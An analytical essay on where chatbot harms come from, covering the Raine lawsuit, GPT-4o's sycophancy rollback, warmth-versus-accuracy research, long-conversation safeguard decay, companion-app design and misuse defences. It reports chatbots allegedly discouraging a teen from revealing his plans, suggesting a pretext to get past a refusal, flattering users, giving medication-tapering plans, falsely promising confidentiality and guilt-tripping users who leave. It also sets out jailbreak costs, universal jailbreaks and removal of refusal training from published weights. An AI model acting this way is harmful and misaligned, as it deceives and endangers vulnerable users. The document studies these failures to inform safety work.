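The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that ChatGPT drew him away from people who could have helped. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out.

If these figures are right, the system flagged his messages for months without triggering any response. The 23 high-confidence flags came to little more than one a week, few enough for a single reviewer to read in full. According to the complaint, the moderation software rated the last photograph he sent at 0% for self-harm risk, although anyone who had read the earlier messages would have understood what it showed. Adding up the flags would have raised the alarm long before then, whereas relying on a single score at the most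 dangerous moment would have missed it.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations, and that doing so "would have revealed" a user in danger. This does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam. That matters because a court may treat a company that ignored a warning differently from one that never built a system to produce it.

OpenAI answered in November 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reports its main points:

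- A full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death.
- He had told the chatbot about several years of suicidal thoughts and other risk factors from before he ever used it.
- He also wrote that he had repeatedly sought help from people close to him, who ignored him.
- ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times.

OpenAI also argued that Adam broke its terms of use and worked around its safeguards, The Decoder reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to behave. The family also alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT itself suggested the innocent explanation that got Adam past a refusal. If that is true, OpenAI's argument that he evaded its safeguards is much weaker, because the chatbot showed him how to get past them.

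OpenAI can cite the more than 100 referrals as evidence that the protocol ran, while the family can cite them as evidence that the system repeatedly recognised the danger and never did more. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) relays a lower count from a *Washington Post* analysis of account data from the family's lawyers, which found 74 suicide warnings. The two counts may not conflict, since OpenAI's wording also covers advice to talk to someone the teenager trusted. Repeating the referral did not prevent his death, though nobody can know what would have happened without it.

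Outsiders cannot yet check the competing accounts against the full record. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December, it added that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

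In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 wrongful-death suits in San Francisco, including *Raine* (California Superior Court, 2026), and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 4 August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers behind four further suits in October expected those to join the coordinated cases as well.

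According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family wants OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent and controls for minors, and automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm. They allege that ChatGPT's memory already included his age, so an age check would have given OpenAI no new information. An alert to his parents seems most likely to have changed the outcome, because they say they did not know what it would have revealed.

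Ending conversations automatically is the hardest of the three to judge. It would stop a chatbot from giving dangerous information, but it could also cut off a frightened teenager when they most need help. A service could instead refuse to discuss methods of self-harm and keep the conversation open while it connects the user to a person.

OpenAI has since added alerts for parents and, in February 2026, withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from the consumer version of ChatGPT. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that on 30 March 2026, about six months after parental controls launched, Mathias asked ChatGPT about ending his life. He died 23 days later. His parents allege that OpenAI knew he was 15 and alerted neither them nor the authorities. If alerts go only to parents who have linked their accounts, families who don't know about the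 feature get no more warning than the Raines did.

### The harms that need these controls

For a few kinds of harm, only interaction controls can help, because the relevant facts, such as the girl's real age and her weekly hours on Wren, exist only in the account or in the world around it. Even a model that received her weekly hours could only suggest that she stop, while the app can close, and no model can contact her mother. These cases belong in P and outside M, to the extent that the controls can stop the harm.

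There is very good evidence that a model cannot know a child's age, how many hours she spends, or whether her parents are unaware of her use. The evidence that current age checks, limits and alerts reduce the harm is poor, and TikTok's minute-and-a-half reduction in use is among the few direct measurements. For now, the case that product-level measures are necessary therefore rests more on what the model cannot know than on what the controls have achieved. Their record so far is little guide to how well the best achievable versions would work, since hardly anyone has tested a lock that works across several apps, or alerts that families get without having to sign up.

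The controls do very little to improve the replies. A perfect age check could move the girl to a teen version that still misses her eating disorder, and a perfect time limit would still let her get a bad reply during the permitted hours. The controls also do less for adults, who have no parent to alert and whose age is no reason to restrict them. Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died by suicide after a conversation in which, according to Oregon's complaint, ChatGPT encouraged him.

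Some harms do not look like a crisis. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her medication, and no court has ruled on the claim. A *New York Times* review of her chats found that she voiced concern about the plan at least 158 times. She was an adult asking an ordinary medical question, which would not have triggered an age check, a break reminder or a suicide detector.

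## Whether conversational harm comes from the model or the product

A model wrote the replies that Wan Bowen's parents blame, but the product around a model also affects what it writes, through standing instructions, memory of earlier chats and the length of conversation that the product encourages. Researchers can find the source of a bad reply by changing either the model or the product and keeping the other fixed. A fault that a model shows in every product probably comes from training, while one that appears under one operator's instructions and disappears under another's comes from the product. Few people have run that comparison, so most of the evidence comes from companies that changed both at once or from outsiders who could test only the finished service.

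### How a model learns to flatter

Sycophancy can begin in behavioural training, when the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rating combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

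User approval is the risky signal because people usually press thumbs-up before they can know whether the advice was good, and they tend to enjoy agreement. Suppose a user asks whether she should quit her job to sell candles. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If it counts for half, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.60. A developer can therefore reward flattery without intending to. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model trained this way as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge its answers instead of improving the answers.

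OpenAI's best-known case of this involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished rolling out an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't disclose how the reward signals were weighted, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

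The update generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour and in a trial with a small group of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and had not asked its testers to look for it, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

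The trial was a poor check because it measured the same thumbs-up ratings that the new signal had trained the model to get. The testers' unease came from a different source, so it deserved more weight despite being vague.

OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, or system prompt, late on Sunday night, and said the change quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. An instruction can evidently dampen a habit that came from training, but OpenAI did not rely on the instruction alone.

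OpenAI blames the problem almost entirely on training and on the tests that should have caught it. It says ChatGPT's memory feature may have played a small part by making sycophancy worse in some cases. But the data that helped distort the training came from the thumbs buttons, which are also part of the product. The episode also illustrates both sides of the argument about shared models. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A two-day rollout could expose all of them to the same fault, and a single rollback then removed it.

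### What friendliness costs

Companion apps compete on warmth, so it matters whether warmth by itself makes a model less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested the original and warm models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

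The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. On medical questions the increase was 8.6 points. The average gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the answers and checked its marking against human judgements.

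Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold versions were about as accurate as the original models, and sometimes more accurate. This makes warmth the likely cause, though the two styles may have differed in other ways.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. A developer relying on those tests would have seen almost nothing wrong. Standard tests rarely include sad users with mistaken beliefs, who are common on companion apps.

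Ibrahim and colleagues also came closest to testing one model under different operators' instructions. They gave the original versions of three of the models a system prompt asking for warmth. Accuracy fell again, but by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest falls, 14 points for one model and 12 for another, came when users stated false beliefs.

An operator like Wren can therefore make a sound model less accurate just by telling it to be affectionate, although the effect varies too much between models to give a single figure. A companion firm that fine-tunes its model for warmth probably does more damage. That fault would lie in the model, even though the original developer had no part in it.

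The results may not fully carry over to commercial services. The training replies came from ordinary chatbot use, not intimate conversations, so the effect could be larger on companion apps. Large companies also use more elaborate training, which might protect accuracy better, and real messages may rarely combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement such as a skilled therapist's replies, but neither remedy has much evidence yet.

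### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly offer a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. "Parts of the model's safety training may degrade," the company wrote. It also said that the classifiers meant to block such answers sometimes underestimated how serious they were. Both the model and a product-level filter were failing, and OpenAI did not say which failed more often.

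The likely mechanism is that a model writes each reply after processing the whole conversation so far, and it tends to continue in the same manner. In a short exchange, its training largely determines that manner, but after 150 messages of sympathetic agreement, the conversation itself is a strong example for the next reply to follow.

Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested this on Character.AI in *No license required*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant, and held one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular characters (four therapists and a psychiatrist). All five ran on the platform's default model, and two eventually gave the user a plan for coming off the medication.

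The therapist character that gave in alternated between caution and encouragement. When the user first suggested stopping the medication, at message 48, it asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. At about message 64 it praised the decision as brave. At message 68 it warned about withdrawal again and advised going through a doctor. At message 97 it supplied a schedule of smaller doses, and by message 115 it was telling the user to "forget the professional advice for a moment". A tester who stopped at message 68 would have recorded that the chatbot had become cautious again. At about message 92 the psychiatrist character was still recommending that the user talk to their own psychiatrist, but it gave in at about message 149.

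These results show that the failure can happen on a popular service, but not how often. With one conversation per character, the difference between the two characters that gave plans and the three that did not could come from their descriptions or from chance. Ten conversations with each would help distinguish these explanations. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the failure on Character.AI comes from the model and how much from the app, because the same service supplies the default model and the app.

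Anthropic's own tests come closer to isolating the model, because they omit the system prompt that its Claude chatbot normally receives. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of longer conversations on those subjects. The longer tests also graded more things, such as whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing, so length does not explain the whole gap. Any weakness the longer tests found still belongs to the model, because no operator's instructions or app design were involved.

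The product still affects how much that weakness matters, because it influences how long conversations get. Character.AI shows no times or dates on messages, which makes it easier to lose track of time. After the tests, the platform sent e-mails announcing that the "therapy bot" had sent a message, with a link back to the same conversation, where there was a new message. If a model becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer, an app that brings people back to the same conversation increases the harm, even though the app did not cause the fault.

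Time limits may therefore have a use that studies of screen time would miss. A limit that ended the conversation and started a new one would also remove much of the text that was moving the model away from its intended behavior, but one that only paused a six-month chat, as Wren's might, would leave all of that text in place.

### What repairs to the model have achieved

In October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three kinds of measurement, each with a different grader.

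| Subject of the conversation | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Automated graders: acceptable answers, August and October versions of GPT-5 | OpenAI's estimate of the fall in undesired answers in live use, compared with August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27%, then 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77%, then 91% | 65% |
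| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50%, then 97% | About 80% |

All three show improvement, and psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers. But the automated scores imply larger falls in bad answers (about 89%, 61% and 94%) than the clinicians found (39%, 52% and 42%). The gap is harder to explain because the clinicians were comparing the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said that the August GPT-5 already handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o did. The automated graders and the clinicians may have graded different conversations, which could explain some of the gap.

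Two features of the automated test probably inflated the new model's score. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around cases that existing models were handling badly, so a new model would probably score higher even without any real improvement. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers and used them both to train the model and to test it. A high score therefore shows that the model learned the guides, and the clinicians provide better evidence that the guides are right.

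The clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time, so an automated score of 92% means that 92% of answers complied with OpenAI's policy, not that 92% were clinically correct. A much better measure may not exist, since a reply to a delusional user can be defensible without being the one every psychiatrist would choose.

The first two columns compare one model with another, so those gains belong to the model. The estimates from live use are harder to attribute. OpenAI said that its estimate for suicide and self-harm fell as it rolled out both the improved model and additional safeguards. It had also widened access to hotlines, added break reminders and begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had announced the plan to send such conversations to reasoning models. Rerouting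 is a product decision, but it is worth making only if a developer has already trained a model that answers better.

The new version also did slightly worse on a test of short factual questions, where its accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and might be noise, but developers should watch for them given the findings on warmth.

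OpenAI also built a set of hard long conversations and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them. But seven months later it was still reporting large gains on long conversations, so the earlier figure probably reflected an easier set of cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the user might harm someone else. These were internal tests, and OpenAI did not say who or what graded them or give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

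The May 2026 improvement came partly from training the model to connect a later request with earlier signs of danger. It also came from "safety summaries", which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations and that ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. The notes are a product-level measure, but training the model to use them well is model-level work. With both in place, safe responses across separate conversations rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI did not report the effect of either measure alone.

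The summaries also weaken the old argument that a model lacks the context to judge a request. If a girl wrote on Monday that she felt like a burden and asked on Thursday how many tablets were dangerous, a model would once have seen only the second message and taken her for a pharmacology student. With a note from Monday, it can treat the question differently. A renter like Wren would have to build such notes itself or buy them, and either way it would have to hold sensitive information about its users.

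Anthropic has also reported gains in the models themselves. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Opus 4.1 did so 56% of the time. In a harder test, Anthropic took real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly and had newer models continue them from the middle. Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 only 36%. To measure sycophancy, Anthropic had one Claude model play a troubled user over dozens of exchanges and another grade the replies, with people checking a sample. The newer models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1.

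But Anthropic also published a much less flattering result. When it gave its models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic had not selected the ones that had gone wrong. Anthropic said the models differed because it had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive in testing, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. This is some of the best evidence that training controls the behaviour, because one company tested two of its models in the same way without a system prompt. It also shows a developer making a model less blunt partly because blunt models are unpleasant to use.

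In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8, performed about as well on user wellbeing, though its replies in some conversations about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than they should have been.

Both companies produced their own figures. The nearest independent check is the test in Oregon's lawsuit, in which the teen version of ChatGPT offered no help in response to a quarter of the crisis prompts. That test covered the whole service, so the failures could come from the model, a filter or both.

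### Harm that a product adds

A model can also behave as its developer intended and still cause harm because of what an operator builds with it. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, the chatbots answered more than a third with an emotional tactic, such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies got people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as ordinary replies did.

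One wellbeing app in the study produced no manipulative farewells, so a companion app can let people leave without them. This suggests that the operators' choices are responsible, but the apps ran on different models, and a model that has learned from romantic fiction might plead with a departing user without being instructed to. The experiments showed how the messages affect people, but not whether the model or the operator was responsible for them. That uncertainty matters less for policy because an operator can test its own chatbot's goodbyes in an afternoon and instruct it to stop sending manipulative ones.

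In November 2025 PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy and running on GPT-4o, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual practices. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. Telling an adult where to find matches is harmless, so the fault there lay in putting a general-purpose model in a toy for small children without adequate limits. The sexual talk is harder to blame on the toy alone, since a better-trained model might have recognized that it was talking to a child and avoided the subject.

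OpenAI could cut off the toy's access to its model without retraining anything. The developer can suspend a customer, but suspension acts on the product and works only after someone has noticed the problem. FoloToy was selling the bear again within weeks, after saying it had strengthened its safeguards.

The Character.AI tests also revealed faults in presentation. While users wait for a reply, the screen shows the three moving dots that usually mean a person is typing. Hengesbach and Winters found one character whose public description called it a licensed therapist, although the company's rules forbid characters that give medical advice. A notice that the character is not a licensed professional disappears once the conversation starts, though a smaller warning to treat everything as fiction remains at the bottom of the screen. Users write the descriptions, but the platform decides whether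 to publish them, and retraining the model would not change them.

All five characters also promised confidentiality, although the company's terms allow it to use and distribute what people write. Since all five did so on the same default model, the promise most likely comes from training. The easiest remedy is still in the product, because the operator knows its own privacy policy and can show a fixed, accurate answer whenever someone asks. Hengesbach and Winters did not measure whether the dots, the missing times or the e-mails made people stay longer, so the argument that these features cause harm relies on plausibility and the company's obvious interest in longer conversations.

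### Why the shares do not add up to 100%

The evidence can't support a figure for how much of the harm from bad replies comes from models and how much from products, such as 60% and 40%. Better evidence might not support one either, even if researchers ran the same crisis conversations on two models under two sets of instructions and had clinicians count the bad replies without knowing which model and instructions produced them.

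| Bad replies per 100 conversations (invented figures) | Plain instructions | "Never break character" |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to stay careful in long conversations | 2 | 6 |
| Model without that training | 8 | 30 |

The worst combination of training and instructions produces 30 bad replies. Better training alone removes 24 of them, better instructions alone remove 22, and doing both removes 28. The separate reductions add up to 46, more than the 28 removed by doing both, because most of the bad replies happen only when a weak model gets a bad instruction, and fixing either one prevents them. One could therefore truthfully attribute 24 of the bad replies to the developer or 22 to the operator.

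In this example, rewriting the instruction is the better first repair for Wren, even though better training would help slightly more. Wren can rewrite a sentence tonight, whereas replacing the model might take months and change the companion's personality for every user. Better training would then remove six of the eight remaining bad replies.

A real version of this test would be cheap by industry standards. Anyone with access to several models and a few companion apps' instructions could run it, repeating each conversation enough times to tell a bad model from a chance result. Operators mostly keep their instructions private, which is probably one reason outsiders have tested finished apps instead. Wren has its instructions, and could start by rerunning last month's most worrying conversations without the line about staying in character.

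## Deliberate misuse and openly released models

Unlike the girl on Wren, a person who wants help with a weapon or a break-in is trying to get a dangerous reply, and he can reword a refused request until something works. The number of bad replies per hundred conversations is therefore a poor guide to the danger he poses. It matters more how much time and money he needs to find a method that works reliably, and whether he could get the same help somewhere else.

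### What a company can do after a refusal

A model that refuses a request usually has no record that the same person tried it in twenty earlier conversations, but the company hosting the model does. Suppose a filter has a 90% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 30 requests has a 96% chance of getting at least one through. If the company closes his account at the third catch, his chance falls to 27%. But if he can open nine more accounts and use each until it is closed, his chance returns to 96%. Suspension does little unless the company can link the new accounts to the old one, for instance through a payment card, a device or a similar sequence of questions.

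A company can also change a filter much faster than a model. Retraining and retesting a model can take weeks, while editing the written policy that a filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard follows might take an afternoon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a slower method. Staff write rules about what is harmful, a model generates example conversations from the rules, and the filter learns from the examples. To address a new threat, staff write new rules and retrain the filter, but not the main model.

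A quick repair may still not work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI testers took six hours to find a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its defences several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

Companies do catch misuse by monitoring accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had noticed suspicious activity on Claude two months earlier and traced it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and breached a few of them. Over ten days Anthropic closed the accounts it found and warned the affected organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, so refusal training had failed many times. Monitoring detected the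 attacks only after some organisations had been breached.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. Such reports are good evidence that monitoring can work, but they don't show how often it does, because the total number of networks could be 50 or 4,000.

Automation may make misuse easier for a hosting company to detect. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes suspected Chinese state-linked attackers who aimed an AI agent at Asian technology firms, where it mapped its target and switched between tools without instructions. An agent like that sends requests for hours, which gives the company hosting the model far more to notice than one odd question. If the attackers run the model on their own computers, no hosting company sees the requests.

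The best outside check on monitoring comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor. In spring 2026 the GAO covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, asking two of them for help planning a bombing and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), all four chatbots' safeguards activated at some point, but investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

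There should have been plenty for monitoring to detect. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) mentions more than 300 prompts in the GAO's discussions with one company. If the investigators sent them all within the 12 hours, they averaged at least one every two and a half minutes, on subjects such as bombs and substations.

The GAO accepts that four trials are too few to support statistical analysis or a ranking of the companies. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience and, as Anthropic pointed out, did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine. The companies have since changed their safeguards, and OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6 Astra generally refused more often and gave safer answers to the same requests, though the GAO did not verify this. The test is therefore weak evidence of how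 much the chatbots added to a terrorist's abilities, but better evidence that monitoring was slow.

Monitoring gets harder when another firm stands between the model and the user. The developer of the model behind Wren can't pick out one fraudster, and suspending Wren would cut off all its customers. The firm that runs Wren could find him, but a small companion firm has little reason to employ anyone to look for fraudsters. The developer could ask its business customers to assign each user an anonymous ID and include it with every request, so that it could count one person's attempts without learning his name.

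### How well Anthropic's filters work

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of any filter. Its filters are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most dangerous requests in a subject, and they found one. The filters raised computing costs by nearly a quarter, and Claude refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

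Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in stages. They replaced separate checks on the request and the reply with one filter that reads them together, since a reply can look harmless without the request. Then they added a first check that uses less compute, an arrangement similar to OpenAI's. In the final version, this first check is a probe, which can flag generously because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check.

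At each stage, paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
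|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the last figure is based on a single discovery. If the final system were no better than the one in the top row, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude. An improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

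Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, comparing the final system with the original, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. Compared with the top row of the table, the fall is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. All these rates are very low. Anthropic measured the final rate on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and found one refusal in 2,000 queries, and some of the refused queries may have deserved a refusal.

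The attempts came from people in a bounty programme, who may be less dangerous than a well-funded team. Cunningham and colleagues note that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using substantial effort and automated tools. The one serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, less than a working week.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and it answered 74% correctly. Under two jailbreak methods, it answered 32% and 49% correctly. A would-be poisoner may therefore get less accurate help with chemistry than honest users do, although the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

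The paper also addresses the problem of safety layers missing the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues ran several filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attack attempts. The probe's scores agreed with an outside filter's less often than two outside filters' scores agreed with each other, and the probe and filter together stopped more attacks than two outside filters. They chose how to weight the scores using the same data they tested on, which inflates the result, though equal weights did nearly as well. Anyone who hosts a model can combine a probe with an outside filter using little extra computation. Wren can't use probes, so the company hosting the model has better tools against misuse, even when a renter can see more about the user.

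### The price of getting past a safeguard

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers got past the safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes on one and in just over seven hours on the other. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. It has tested many companies' systems and found a universal jailbreak for every one.

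AISI also found that protection outside biology is often much weaker, and that more capable models are not reliably harder to trick. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences, so a company can improve its protection without waiting for a more capable model.

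In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would pay to find a method that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no method that worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

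An organised criminal group could easily afford $14,000. FAR.AI also warns that skilled attackers would do better than its low-effort method, which for some models multiplied the number of working jailbreaks by ten. But the price probably understates the protection on a hosted service in one respect, because someone who makes thousands of failed attempts gives the company thousands of chances to notice them.

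An attacker can also choose the cheapest system that is good enough. Strong filters on Claude therefore do little to prevent misuse if Grok can do the same task just as well for $58 of effort. Filters help most when only the best-protected models can perform the task.

### What publication removes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can run the model themselves. UK AISI finds that people can remove the model's refusal training cheaply and quickly. In 2024, the researcher Dmitrii Volkov reported doing this on a single graphics processor in one minute for the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 and in half an hour for the 70-billion-parameter version.

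| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Anyone with modest skill can remove it |
| Filters | The host runs them on every message | Each user decides whether to run them |
| Account monitoring | The host can suspend and report people | There is no account |
| Repairs | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who choose the new version |
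| Knowledge left out of training | The model lacks it | The model still lacks it, unless someone supplies it |

If Wren built its companion on an open-weight model, its filters, age checks and crisis messages would protect the girl as well as before, because she talks to the model through the app. But someone who wants to avoid product-level measures can run the published model without them. Commercial hosts, which run open models for customers who lack the hardware, can also filter and monitor use, but a determined attacker will pick a host that doesn't.

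Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. Its safeguards were weak even before the weights were published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that they did not stop the model from trying to write attack software or carry out hacking operations. Publishing the weights therefore removed less protection than it would have for a well-guarded model.

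The effect of a provider's filter on an open model is hard to measure. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, with the published weights on another host without one. But the model reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service and not on the other host, so any difference could come from the reasoning or the filter.

Open-weight models cannot be recalled once they are published. Even so, the White House's planned programme for testing advanced models before release will leave them out, according to Reuters' sources cited in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*.

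### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it has learned, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, the attacker has to teach the model the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested how much harder that is by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data in several stages and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

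The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat text, roughly the length of 2,500 novels. This was more than ten times better than existing protections that developers add after training. Filtering did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

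A large limitation, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Someone who already has the right scientific papers could paste them in and ask for an explanation. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for. It helps less as models get better at searching the web, because the model can find the papers itself. A hosted service could catch such a conversation with a separate filter, but nothing would catch it on a downloaded model.

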